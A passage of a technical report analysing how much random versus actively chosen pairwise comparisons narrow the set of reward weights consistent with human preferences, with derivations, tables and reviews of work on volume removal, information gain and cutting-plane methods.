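Goemans and Williamson used this fact in their 1995 algorithm for the maximum cut problem, which is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Tutorial notes from the University of Toronto derive the fact from the same picture.

The delivery robot example shows how much the angle matters. The weights (−10, −1), which sent the robot the wrong way when the short detour closed, are only 12.7 degrees from the true weights (−3, −1). An isotropic random constraint has a 7 percent chance of eliminating them. They have a 60 percent chance of surviving seven such constraints, whereas a weight vector at right angles to w* has a 0.78 percent chance.

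### From one weight vector to the whole set

If the constraints are independent, w survives k of them with probability (1 − θ/π)^k. The average remaining fraction is the average of this probability over all weight vectors in the starting set. Here the starting set is the Euclidean ball, where a region's share of the volume depends only on the directions it covers.

The average has to take account of how many weight vectors lie at each angle. With three features, the directions at angle θ from w* form a circle of latitude, with w* as the pole. Its radius is proportional to sin θ, so there are many directions near the equator and few near the poles. With n features, the circle becomes a sphere of n − 2 dimensions, and its size is proportional to sin^(n−2) θ. Therefore

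average remaining fraction = ∫ (1 − θ/π)^k sin^(n−2) θ dθ ÷ ∫ sin^(n−2) θ dθ

with both integrals running from 0 to π. Hug and Schneider (2015), in *Random conical tessellations*, derive this expression for the cell that contains a fixed vector when random hyperplanes through the origin divide up space. They start at the fixed vector and ask how far one can travel in a given direction before meeting a hyperplane. Their subject is random cones, and they do not discuss rewards. The comparison with Corollary 1 and the numbers below are calculated here from their formula.

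For k = 1, the expression correctly gives one half. Since sin θ = sin(π − θ), the average angle is a right angle.

From k = 2 on, the fraction left is larger than 1/2^k. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a curve that bends upwards is at least its value at the average point. The curve (1 − θ/π)^k bends upwards for these values of k. For example, two weight vectors at 45 and 135 degrees from w* survive one constraint with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, which average 1/2. They survive two constraints with probabilities of 9/16 and 1/16, which average 5/16 instead of 1/4. The average is higher because the closer vector's probability exceeds 1/4 by more than the farther vector's falls short of it.

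### Two features

With two features, every angle is equally likely. Writing t for θ/π, the average remaining fraction is

∫₀¹ (1 − t)^k dt = 1/(k + 1)

The same result follows without calculus. Seven random lines through the origin, together with the direction of w*, give eight random points on a half-turn. These points divide it into eight gaps, each averaging 22.5 degrees. The feasible set consists of the two gaps next to w*, so on average it spans 45 degrees, or 12.5 percent of the disc.

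Corollary 1 gives 0.78 percent for seven constraints, which is 16 times too small. Reducing ambiguity by 99 percent on average takes 99 constraints, not seven, because k + 1 must reach 100.

Seven random constraints have only a 0.8 percent chance of leaving a wedge that covers 1 percent of the disc or less, which means a wedge at most 3.6 degrees wide. An even chance of a 99 percent reduction requires 84 constraints, and a 95 percent chance requires 236. If the formula's average were right, 11 constraints would be enough to guarantee the 95 percent chance, by Markov's inequality.

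### More features

With three features, integrating by parts twice gives a recurrence. If A_k is the average remaining fraction after k constraints, then

A_k = 1/2 − (k(k − 1)/π²) × A_{k−2}

starting from A₀ = 1 and A₁ = 1/2. This gives 29.7 percent after two constraints and 6.3 percent after seven. For larger numbers of features, the integral can be evaluated in a similar way or numerically.

| Features | Left after 2 | Left after 7 | Constraints for 90% | For 99% | For 99.9% |
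|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 12.5% | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 3 | 29.7% | 6.3% | 6 | 21 | 69 |
| 10 | 26.1% | 1.7% | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 100 | 25.1% | 0.85% | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Logarithmic formula | 25% | 0.78% | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The last three columns give the smallest number of constraints needed to bring the average remaining fraction down to the target. The formula is badly wrong for two or three features, slightly too low for ten, and almost exact for a hundred.

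Cover's count of the possible cells explains only part of the shortfall. Seven hyperplanes in ten dimensions produce all 128 cells, so the average cell holds 0.78 percent of the ball, as in the formula. But the average remaining fraction is more than twice as large, because w* tends to lie in a large cell. Hug and Schneider show that, under isotropic hyperplanes, the cell around a fixed vector has the same shape statistics as a cell picked with probability proportional to its volume. With two features and many constraints, the cell around w* covers on average 1/(k + 1) of the disc, almost twice the average cell's 1/(2k).

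Once k is much larger than n, the average remaining fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/k^(n−1). Only weight vectors at angles of order 1/k from w* still have a reasonable chance of surviving, and a cone that narrow occupies a share of the ball proportional to 1/k^(n−1). Each further halving then requires a fixed percentage increase in the number of constraints, so the decrease is no longer exponential. The number of constraints has to double with two features, rise by 41 percent with three, and rise by about 8 percent with ten. A learner with ten features and 100 random constraints therefore needs about eight more to halve what remains, whereas under Corollary 1 it would need one.

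### The faulty step in the proof

The earlier example had 1,000 false weight vectors and 100 half-spaces, each with a list of the 500 vectors it eliminates. Now suppose there are two features and the directions of the half-spaces are spread evenly.

The first draw removes 500 weight vectors. A weight vector at angle θ is on a share θ/π of the lists, which ranges from none to all, and the first draw is more likely to remove a vector that is on many lists. The 500 removed vectors were therefore on 66.7 lists on average, not the 50 given by the even-spread assumption. Removing them deletes about 33,300 of the 50,000 entries instead of 25,000, leaving about 16,700. The second draw then removes about 167 weight vectors instead of 250. Over the first four draws, J falls from 1,000 to 500, 333, 250 and 200, in agreement with 1/(k + 1).

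The weight vectors that survive a constraint are, on average, closer to w* than the original set. With two features, a false weight vector starts out at an average angle of 90 degrees from w*. After one constraint, the average survivor is at 60 degrees, so only a third of all half-spaces would eliminate it. The share p in the proof is supposed to stay at one half, but it falls with every draw.

| Features | Share removed by the 1st constraint | By the 2nd | By the 8th |
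|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 40.5% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 47.8% | 37.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 49.8% | 48.6% |
| Even-spread assumption | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are how much each constraint reduces the average remaining fraction. With ten features, the hundredth constraint reduces it by about 8 percent.

Even if comparisons are not isotropic, they cannot satisfy the assumption as long as they are drawn independently. Let q(w) be the probability that a random comparison eliminates w. Except for vectors exactly on a boundary, which have no volume, each comparison eliminates exactly one of w and −w, so q(w) + q(−w) = 1. Because the starting set is symmetric about the origin, q averages one half over it. Since w survives k independent draws with probability (1 − q(w))^k, Jensen's inequality gives an average remaining fraction of at least 1/2^k.

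For two or more constraints, equality requires q(w) to be one half for practically every w. The even-spread assumption amounts to this condition when R is negligible. The condition fails near the true weights w*, because a weight vector close enough to w* agrees with it on nearly every comparison. So from the second constraint onwards, independent random draws leave more than Corollary 1 allows, for every true reward and every distribution of comparisons.

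Brown and colleagues draw without repeats, which makes a difference when there are very few comparisons. With the robot's three comparisons, two independent draws leave 29.7 percent of the disc on average, while two draws without repeats leave 19.5 percent. With billions of comparisons, a repeat is so unlikely that the draws are practically independent.

The fraction can come very close to 1/2^k if nearly all the comparisons are between trajectories with almost equal true returns. The boundary of such a comparison passes close to w*. If such boundaries surround w*, they eliminate nearby weight vectors about as often as distant ones. But a random draw would rarely consist of such comparisons when there are only a few features.

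### Why the formula works when there are many features

In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The angle between w* and a random weight vector averages 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of 52 degrees for two features, 19 for ten, 5.8 for a hundred, and 1.3 for 2,000. With many features, almost every false weight vector is therefore on about half of the lists, as the proof assumes. Vectors near w* still violate the assumption, but they occupy so little of the volume that they do not affect the average until most of the others have been eliminated.

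An expansion of the integral shows how long this lasts. As long as k² is small compared with n, the average remaining fraction is larger than 1/2^k by a factor of about

1 + 0.2 k(k − 1)/n

For seven constraints and 100 features, this gives a factor of 1.085; the exact value is 1.088. For ten constraints and 2,000 features, the factor is 1.009. Ten random constraints then leave 0.099 percent of the volume, compared with 0.098 percent if each constraint halved it exactly, so they remove 99.9 percent.

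The error affects the number of constraints less than it affects the remaining fraction. If the fraction is twice as large as predicted, a learner with many features can make up the difference with about one more constraint. The formula's constraint count is therefore a good approximation while k is small compared with n, but its remaining fraction is accurate only while k is small compared with the square root of n. Corollary 1 is correct for the first few constraints on a reward with many features, but it wrongly extends their rate of progress to every x and every n.

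### The same slowdown in learning theory

Machine learning researchers have studied this problem as learning a linear separator, which sorts points into two classes by which side of a hyperplane they are on. If the hyperplane passes through the origin, learning it from labelled points is the same as learning reward weights from comparisons. Each point is a difference in feature counts, and its label is the person's answer. The points arrive at random in passive learning, while in active learning the learner chooses which labels to request.

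The usual measure of success is the error ε, the probability that the learned weights give the wrong answer for a new random point. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, prove that passive learning takes a number of labels of order

(n + log(1/δ))/ε

to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ. They prove a lower bound of the same order, so no passive method can do better by more than a constant factor. For points spread uniformly over a ball, Long had established this rate in earlier work, leaving aside how much computation it takes. The 2012 result covers the wider class of log-concave distributions, which includes the normal distribution and the uniform distribution over any convex set. It assumes that all labels are correct and that the true separator passes through the origin.

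At this rate, ten times as many random comparisons are needed to reduce the error from 10 percent to 1 percent. For active learning under the same assumptions, Balcan and Long give an upper bound of order

(n + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) × log(1/ε)

under which the same improvement only about doubles the number of labels. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009), in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, had already obtained a rate of n log(1/ε), up to smaller logarithmic factors, for points distributed uniformly over the sphere.

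Random constraints do not keep halving the remaining volume as the error becomes small. Halving the angle of a narrow cone around w* shrinks its volume by a factor of about 2^(n−1). If each random constraint halved the volume, halving the error would take about n − 1 constraints, and reaching error ε would take about n log₂(1/ε). That is roughly the active rate, which Corollary 1 would give for random comparisons, but it is incompatible with the lower bound for passive learning when ε is small. Balcan and Long explain their passive result by noting that once a hypothesis is good, examples that improve it further take longer to arrive. The elimination rates in the table above fall for the same reason.

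The same problem arises in one-bit compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from only the sign of each measurement, positive or negative. The signal corresponds to the reward weights, and each sign to the answer to a comparison. As with rewards, the signs give information about the signal's direction but not its length. In *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors*, Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011) consider signals with at most s nonzero components out of n. They prove that after k measurements, the worst-case distance between the true signal and the reconstruction cannot fall faster than in proportion to s/k, whatever the reconstruction method.

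This limit applies to any set of measurements fixed in advance, so random measurements are not an especially bad choice. Jacques and colleagues show that, without noise, isotropic random measurements come within a logarithmic factor of the limit, with high probability and for all such signals at once. In their simulations, the average error followed the optimal rate without the extra factor. The result also suggests that irrelevant features need not require many extra measurements in reward learning. If a learner knows that only s of its n features matter, but not which ones, the number of random measurements sufficient for a given accuracy grows with s times the logarithm of n.

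The slowdown is most severe when the goal is to recover a complete ranking, because one missing comparison can leave two adjacent items in doubt. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study objects at known positions in a space of d dimensions. A person ranks them by their distance from an unknown reference point, and all answers are consistent with the ranking. (Ranking by a weighted sum of features fits into the same model.) The answers to all possible pairs confine the reference point to one cell, which has at least d sides. A random selection of pairs identifies the ranking only if it includes every pair that forms a side of this cell. If the selection contains m of the N possible pairs, the probability of this is at most

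C(m, d)/C(N, d)

Ten objects in three dimensions form 45 pairs, and a random selection must contain at least 36 of them before this limit reaches one half. Jamieson and Nowak conclude that a learner must ask for almost all the comparisons if it picks them at random, but only slightly more than d log N₀ on average if it chooses each one based on earlier answers. Here N₀ is the number of objects, and the average assumes that every possible ranking is equally likely.

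An exact ranking is a stricter goal than a small feasible set, since leaving out one side of the set may add only a sliver of volume. But the geometry also explains why most random constraints contribute so little. A formula of Cover and Efron, which Hug and Schneider restate with its misprints corrected, gives the average number of sides of a cell. For 100 random hyperplanes in ten dimensions, the average is just under 18. The cell around w* tends to be larger than average and to have more sides, but as constraints accumulate, a smaller and smaller share of them form its sides. Removing any of the others would leave the feasible set unchanged.

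## Can well-chosen comparisons do what random ones cannot?

Random constraints become less effective as the feasible set shrinks, because more of their hyperplanes miss it. A learner that waits for each answer before choosing its next question can pick hyperplanes that cut the remaining set. If it can ask about any normal, it can split the set in half by volume each time, so every answer removes half. Seven answers leave 1/128 of the starting volume, a reduction of 99.2 percent, for any true reward and any number of features. Corollary 1 gives this same rate for random constraints, and no method can be faster on average.

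### Cutting through the middle

For the delivery robot, which has two features, bisection is a binary search on an angle. The range of possible directions is 180 degrees after the first answer, 90 after the second and 2.8 after the seventh. Seven isotropic random constraints leave 45 degrees on average.

How much well-chosen comparisons help depends heavily on the number of features. With two features, a 99 percent reduction in volume takes seven bisecting comparisons or 99 random constraints, but with a hundred features seven random constraints are enough. With more features, random constraints fall behind only at larger reductions. Twenty bisecting comparisons leave less than a millionth of the volume. Matching that takes about 2,220 isotropic random constraints with three features, 42 with ten and 22 with a hundred.

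With two features, a much simpler rule than bisection captures most of the benefit. The learner still draws comparisons at random but skips any whose answer it can already work out from the feasible set. The boundaries of the comparisons it asks about fall uniformly across the remaining wedge, and such a cut leaves two thirds of the wedge on average. Eleven answers bring the average remaining fraction below 1 percent. The learner still has to search through many random comparisons to find those eleven, but the person doesn't have to answer the rest.

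Finding a hyperplane that cuts the set exactly in half can be difficult with many features. It is easier to cut through the centroid, the average of all the points in the set, because a learner can estimate it by averaging random points from the set. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that any hyperplane through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of the volume on each side. The worst case is a cone cut parallel to its base. In n dimensions, the centroid of a cone lies n/(n + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so the cut produces a smaller cone with (n/(n + 1))^n of the volume. This fraction is 4/9 for a triangle and falls towards 1/e as n grows.

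The feasible set is always convex, since it is an intersection of half-spaces with a ball. Each centroid cut therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e of it, about 63 percent, whichever way the person answers. Eleven such cuts guarantee a 99 percent reduction, because 0.632^11 is 0.6 percent. (Ten are enough if one counts the first at its true value, an exact half.)

The boundary of a comparison must pass through the origin as well as the centroid, so its normal must be perpendicular to the line between them. With three or more features, many normals satisfy this condition, and the learner can look among them for a pair of trajectories that exists and that a person can judge.

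Market researchers used this geometry before reward-learning researchers did. In the polyhedral method that Toubia, Hauser and Simester published in 2004, the unknown weights describe how much a customer values each product feature. Each choice between products cuts the polyhedron of weights that fit the earlier choices, and the method picks questions that cut across the polyhedron's longest axes.

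### Volume removal with trajectories that exist

A robot can't usually produce an arbitrary difference in feature counts, because its trajectories must obey the laws of motion. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed searching the possible trajectories for the pair whose comparison removes the most volume.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate the objective. Let p(yes|w) be the probability that a person with weights w prefers trajectory A to trajectory B. The learner chooses the pair that maximises

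min { E[1 − p(yes|w)], E[1 − p(no|w)] }

where E is the average over the learner's current beliefs about w. If people never make mistakes, p(yes|w) is always 0 or 1, so E[1 − p(yes|w)] is simply the share of the feasible set that a "yes" would remove. Maximising the smaller of the two shares means getting as close as possible to an even split.

If people sometimes make mistakes, an answer makes some weight vectors less likely without ruling them out. The learner multiplies each vector's probability by the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer, and the total probability before rescaling to 1 takes the place of volume. Bıyık and Sadigh approximate the learner's beliefs with 1,000 sampled weight vectors.

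A greedy learner, which picks the best question one step at a time, may miss a better plan that looks further ahead. But Sadigh and colleagues proved that if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. Bıyık and Sadigh restate this guarantee.

The reason is that questions have diminishing returns. A question asked later removes no more volume than it would have removed earlier, because the set it cuts is smaller. Suppose the best strategy can remove a volume V with m questions. Some available question must then close at least 1/m of the gap between V and what the greedy learner has removed so far, because otherwise the m questions together could not close it. Each greedy question therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap, and after m ln(1/ε) questions at most a fraction ε of the original gap remains.

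The guarantee allows the greedy learner to do much worse than the best strategy. Suppose the best strategy removes 99.9 percent of the volume in ten answers. With ε = 0.01, the greedy learner may need 47 answers and still leave 1.1 percent, 11 times as much as the best strategy leaves. Lowering that bound to 0.2 percent takes 70 answers. The guarantee is also relative to the best strategy for the available trajectories. If no available question splits the set well, that strategy is slow too, so the guarantee does not imply anything close to a logarithmic rate.

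Computing each question also takes time. In a later user study by the same research group, several people complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each one. To save time, Bıyık and Sadigh generate questions in batches, ten at a time in their experiments. The ten questions that score best individually tend to be near-duplicates, so one of their algorithms repeatedly finds the two most similar candidates and drops the less informative one. However, questions in a batch can't be chosen based on the answers to others in the same batch. With two features, ten lines through a wedge make at most 11 pieces, so a batch of ten gives at most 3.5 bits, whereas ten bisecting questions asked one by one give 10. The theoretical guarantee for batches of size b requires b times as many questions, because the proof pessimistically counts only one useful question per batch.

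### A perfect question that nobody can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) pointed out that a robot that chooses questions using only its own uncertainty tends to ask ones that are very hard for people to answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast to merge, with every speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour equally likely. Asking whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour would split this range in half, but no passenger can tell the two speeds apart.

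Volume removal does not avoid such questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing a trajectory with itself is a global optimum of the method's objective. Whatever the weights, the person picks either copy with probability one half. Either answer therefore halves every probability, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling the total to 1 restores the learner's original beliefs. Bıyık and colleagues write that the 2017 guarantee is little evidence of how well the robot learns, because it concerns the volume before rescaling.

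Their replacement is information gain. The learner chooses the question that maximises

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term is how uncertain the learner is about the answer. The second is how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the weights the person might have. If the options are identical, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. If half of the candidate weights clearly favour A and the other half clearly favour B, the first term is still one bit but the second is zero, so the gain is a full bit. Without human error the second term always vanishes, and information gain and volume removal rank questions in the same order.

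Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal, but it has no comparable theoretical guarantee. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two in four simulated tasks, with 100 repeats each and a pool of 500,000 candidate questions. Learning was faster with information gain in every task. Information gain remained ahead when the simulated people could also answer "about equal", an option that helped volume removal a great deal.

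Real people then tested both methods, 15 on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from information gain. These experiments show which method is better, but they don't compare either one with random questions.

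Bisection itself also leads to hard questions. After seven bisecting answers, the robot's wedge is 2.8 degrees wide, so the eighth boundary passes within 1.4 degrees of the true weights. If the eighth question compares two routes whose feature counts are as far apart as those of the short detour and the straight route, their true returns differ by at most 0.17 points. Under the earlier model of human error with β = 1, the person then picks the better route at most 54 percent of the time, so the answer provides at most 0.005 bits of information.

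A learner can compensate by comparing routes that differ more. If the differences in mud and in number of actions are both six times as large, the boundary stays where it is, but the returns can differ by a whole point and the answer can provide up to 0.16 bits of information. To keep its questions equally informative, though, the learner has to double the difference in feature counts every time the wedge halves, which makes it about a thousand times larger after ten halvings. Real trajectories can differ only so much, so under this model of error the learner can't sustain the logarithmic rate indefinitely, even with perfectly chosen questions.

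### Tests against random choice

In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that volume removal converged to the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses a maze to measure the difference between well-chosen and random queries. The learner chooses an environment rather than a comparison and watches an agent behave optimally in it, so each round provides many half-space constraints.

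The maze was a 10 by 10 grid with a separate reward for each cell. One random cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner could change the environment only by placing walls. In each round, the greedy learner sampled ten random mazes and picked the one with the largest worst-case reduction in volume. Two other learners chose their mazes at random. One placed each wall with equal probability, and the other used more varied layouts.

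After 25 rounds, the greedy learner's largest error in any cell was 0.27 on average over 20 simulations, compared with 0.97 for the better random learner. The greedy learner had reached 0.97 after 16 rounds. A learner that saw only one maze had an error above 5, even with the best maze and settings found.

So choosing the mazes cut the number of rounds needed for that level of accuracy by about a third, a much smaller reduction than the one from 99 constraints to seven in the two-feature case. But the greedy learner had only ten mazes to choose from in each round, and its advantage was still growing. The random learners seemed to have stopped improving, and Amin and Singh suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from typical random mazes.

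A good starting point can reduce the number of questions needed even more than good selection can. In another experiment, Bıyık and colleagues gave a volume-removal learner one demonstration before its first comparison. Without the demonstration, the learner needed 30 comparisons in the driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with the robot arm to do as well as it had with the demonstration and ten comparisons. The experiment used simulated people and only eight repeats. On the robot arm, three demonstrations worked less well than one because their quality was poor.

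### Where the number of features comes back

Bisection reduces volume at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of features, n, but most users of a learned reward care about the error in the weights. Once that error is small, halving it takes about n − 1 bisecting answers, so any bound on accuracy must depend on n.

A theorem by Amin and Singh seems at first to avoid most of this requirement. If the learner may design any environment, on the order of log(n/ε) experiments are enough to determine all n rewards to within ε. Each state has its own reward, so the reward function is linear, with one feature per state. The learner can recover the rewards only up to scale and an added constant, so the theorem sets the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1.

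The learner first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. In each experiment, it pairs off the remaining candidates and lets the agent choose, in each pair, whether to stay where it is or move to the other state, which eliminates half of them. A second tournament finds the worst state. In each of the other states, the learner then offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent switches determines the state's reward, and a binary search finds this value for all the states in parallel.

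With 1,024 states and an accuracy of 0.001, the procedure takes 30 experiments: ten for each of the two tournaments and ten for the binary search. The number of experiments stays low because the size of each one grows with the number of features. A single experiment can include up to a thousand comparisons, and the whole procedure uses about 12,000, or 12 per state.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the problem to a person and an agent who face a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward R, while the person's unknown weights w* stay the same. The person acts on the sum of the two, so a demonstration shows that (w* + R)·(Φ_A − Φ_B) ≥ 0. Because R is known, the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin, and the learner can learn the size of the weights as well as their direction.

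If the agent chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs is of order log(1/ε) and does not depend on n. In every state, the person chooses between staying and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. By adjusting R, the agent runs a binary search on all the states at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate them all to within 0.01, though each one again contains an answer for every state.

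In a more realistic setting, the agent doesn't choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. Amin and colleagues count these mistakes. Their algorithm encloses the feasible set in an ellipsoid and acts as if the ellipsoid's centre were the true weights. A mistake shows which side of a hyperplane through the centre contains the true weights, so every mistake cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, even if the tasks are chosen adversarially. The algorithm then fits the smallest new ellipsoid around the remaining half.

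The new ellipsoid includes much of the region that the cut just removed. With ten features, its volume is guaranteed to shrink by only 4.4 percent per mistake, so halving it may take about 15 mistakes. The resulting upper bound on mistakes is of order n² log(n/ε), and the explicit formula gives about 1,570 for ten features and ε = 0.01. Amin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order n log(1/ε). In their construction, each task tests one weight at the midpoint of the interval the agent still considers possible. Any agent is then wrong about half the time, and halving every interval takes n tasks.

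Most of the gap between the two bounds closes if the agent acts on the centroid of the feasible set itself. By Grünbaum's theorem, every mistake then removes at least 37 percent of the volume. The rest of the proof carries over, including the step showing that mistakes never eliminate weights within ε/2 of the truth. The number of mistakes is therefore at most about 2.2 n ln(4/ε), which has the same order as the lower bound and comes to about 130 in the example. However, every round requires more computation, because the centroid of a many-sided body is much harder to find than the centre of an ellipsoid.

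### A recent proposal for designing the questions

Shi and Knox (2026) give the same kind of bound for comparisons in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They construct pairs of trajectories from scratch instead of selecting them from recorded runs. The number of comparisons is of order n log κ, where n is the number of features, κ = nR/ε, R is the radius of the box that contains the initial weights, and ε is the error tolerance. With ten features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 100, but the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor. The proposal is theoretical, with no simulation or user study.

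The bound comes from cutting-plane methods in convex optimisation. These methods compute a central point of the feasible set and pass it to a separation oracle, which either accepts the point or returns a hyperplane that separates it from the entire target region. A person comparing two trajectories differs from such an oracle in two ways.

One difference is that the oracle's hyperplane may lie anywhere, whereas the boundary of a comparison must pass through the origin. Shi and Knox do not explain how to make the boundary pass through the computed centre too. As with the centroid, the learner can do this by choosing a normal perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centre.

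The other difference, which is harder to remove, is who picks the direction of the cut. An oracle picks a direction that keeps the whole target region, for instance all weights within ε of the true weights w*. In a comparison, the learner picks the direction and the person only reports which side w* is on, so the cut keeps w* but may remove some of the weights near it. With correct answers, the theory then guarantees only that the feasible set becomes too small to contain a ball of radius ε. Some remaining weight vectors may still be farther than ε from w*, because a set can be very thin in one direction and long in another.

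Shi and Knox start from the cube in which every weight is between 0 and 1, which assumes that the designer already knows whether each feature is good or bad. With n features, that assumption provides n bits of information before the first question, and with ten it removes 99.9 percent of the cube from −1 to 1. They also list consistency as an advantage of their method. Every question cuts through the interior of the feasible set, so both answers are still possible and neither can conflict with an earlier one. But this also means that a mistaken answer goes unnoticed. It permanently eliminates the true weights, and all later answers will fit the wrong region. With random comparisons, many questions are wasted on what the learner already knows, but some of those redundant answers would expose the error.

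## Does a small feasible set mean the reward is nearly right?

To use a learned reward, someone has to pick one weight vector from the feasible set and let an agent act on it. It therefore matters how far the remaining vectors are from the true weights w*, or how badly an agent would behave under them, and the set's volume measures neither. With many features, the set can lose 99 percent of its volume while the remaining vectors are still almost unrelated to w*.

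### A small set that reaches far

The length of a weight vector doesn't affect how it ranks trajectories, so its accuracy depends on the angle θ (in degrees) between it and w*. The vector misranks the pair in an isotropic random comparison with probability θ/180, or half the time at 90 degrees, and any comparison it misranks eliminates the vector.

The most compact set of directions around w* is a cap, which contains every direction within a certain angle of w*. So if 1 percent of the starting ball remains, some of the remaining directions must be at least as far from w* as the edge of a cap that holds 1 percent of all directions. The table gives this angle, calculated for this report from the geometry of the sphere.

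| Features | Edge of a cap holding 1% of directions | Comparisons answered wrongly at the edge | Minimum answers to get within 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8° | 1% | 4 |
| 3 | 11.5° | 6.4% | 7 |
| 10 | 46.8° | 26% | 24 |
| 100 | 76.6° | 43% | 252 |
| 2,000 | 87.0° | 48% | 5,050 |

With two features, a 99 percent reduction can mean that every surviving reward is within two degrees of the truth. With a hundred features, some survivors are always more than 76 degrees away. Most are nearly that far away, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional cap is close to its edge. In a cap centered on w* that covers 1 percent of the sphere, half the rewards are more than 75 degrees from w*.

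Random constraints leave a much less compact region than a cap. With a hundred features, seven random constraints remove about 99 percent of the volume, and the eighth removes 48.6 percent of what is left. That 48.6 percent is also the average share of comparisons that the rewards left after seven constraints rank incorrectly, so their average angle from w* is about 87 degrees, compared with 90 degrees before any constraints. Corollary 1 of Brown and colleagues is most accurate for rewards with many features, where a percentage reduction in volume is least informative about the reward.

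The same geometry gives a minimum number of answers for a required accuracy. Take a cap with angle ε, and place a hemisphere of radius sin ε on its edge. The hemisphere bulges out further than the cap, so it has at least as much surface area. The cap therefore holds at most ½ sin^(n−1) ε of all directions. If every survivor is to be within ε of w*, the feasible set has to fit inside the cap. Since k answers divide the starting set into at most 2^k parts, guaranteeing this for every possible w* takes at least

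1 + (n − 1) log₂(1/sin ε)

answers. For ten degrees, this gives 24 answers with ten features and 252 with a hundred, however well the learner chooses its questions. (The exact cap areas raise these minimums to 26 and 255.)

Guaranteeing that a learner will outperform its demonstrator requires even more accuracy. In the earlier example, the learned reward had to be within 0.035 of the true reward in every state. If the weights have length 1 and each state's feature vector has length at most 1, this can require the angle between the learned and true weights to be at most two degrees. Reaching that accuracy takes at least 45 answers with ten features and 480 with a hundred. Seven constraints are enough to shrink the feasible set by 99 percent, but they are far too few in either case.

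### A tiny set that leaves a feature open

A feasible set can also be very small because it is thin in one direction, even if the constraints have not shortened it in another. Suppose the delivery robot's reward has a third feature, the number of people it disturbs, and all the routes the person compares disturb the same number. The third component of every normal is then zero, so no comparison limits the third weight, and the feasible set is a wedge that runs the full length of the third axis.

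The original two comparisons leave a wedge of 15.3 degrees, which is 4.2 percent of the three-dimensional ball, as it was of the disc. Seven bisecting comparisons would leave a wedge of 2.8 degrees, or 0.78 percent. The weights (−3, −1, −20) and (−3, −1, 20), scaled down to fit in the ball, both remain feasible. A robot with the first weights would cross six mud patches to avoid disturbing one person, while a robot with the second would cross six to disturb someone.

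More comparisons of the same kind narrow the wedge towards a half-plane, which has no volume. The reduction in ambiguity can therefore get arbitrarily close to 100 percent without settling whether disturbing people is good or bad. The proof of Corollary 1 doesn't rule this out, because it requires R, the part of the starting set that no comparison can remove, to have negligible volume, and a half-plane meets that requirement.

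This does no harm in the building where the comparisons took place, because every route there disturbs the same number of people, so the third weight never affects a decision. It becomes a problem in a building where some routes disturb more people than others.

### Units, and differences that don't matter

The reduction in volume also depends on the units of the features. Suppose each of the robot's actions takes ten seconds. If the learner measures time in seconds instead of actions, the penalty per second is a tenth of the penalty per action, so the same two answers put the mud penalty between 20 and 50 times the penalty per second. The next table shows how much ambiguity the two answers remove with each choice of units, if the starting set is a disc in both cases.

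| Units | Range for the ratio of penalties | Width of the wedge | Ambiguity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud patches, actions | 2 to 5 | 15.3° | 95.8% |
| Mud patches, seconds | 20 to 50 | 1.7° | 99.5% |
| Square metres of mud (3 per patch), actions | 0.67 to 1.67 | 25.3° | 93.0% |

The robot has learned the same thing in all three cases. Changing the units alone would stretch the feasible set and the starting set equally, leaving the percentage unchanged. The percentage changes because the learner draws a new disc in the new units, which is an ellipse in the old ones.

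Lazzati and Metelli try to remove this kind of arbitrariness for learning from demonstrations. They limit the values that an optimal policy can achieve and how much worse any single action can be, whereas others start from a cube of rewards. They prove that every deterministic policy is then optimal for an equal volume of rewards. But this equality may fail in another environment, so the starting set is neutral only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

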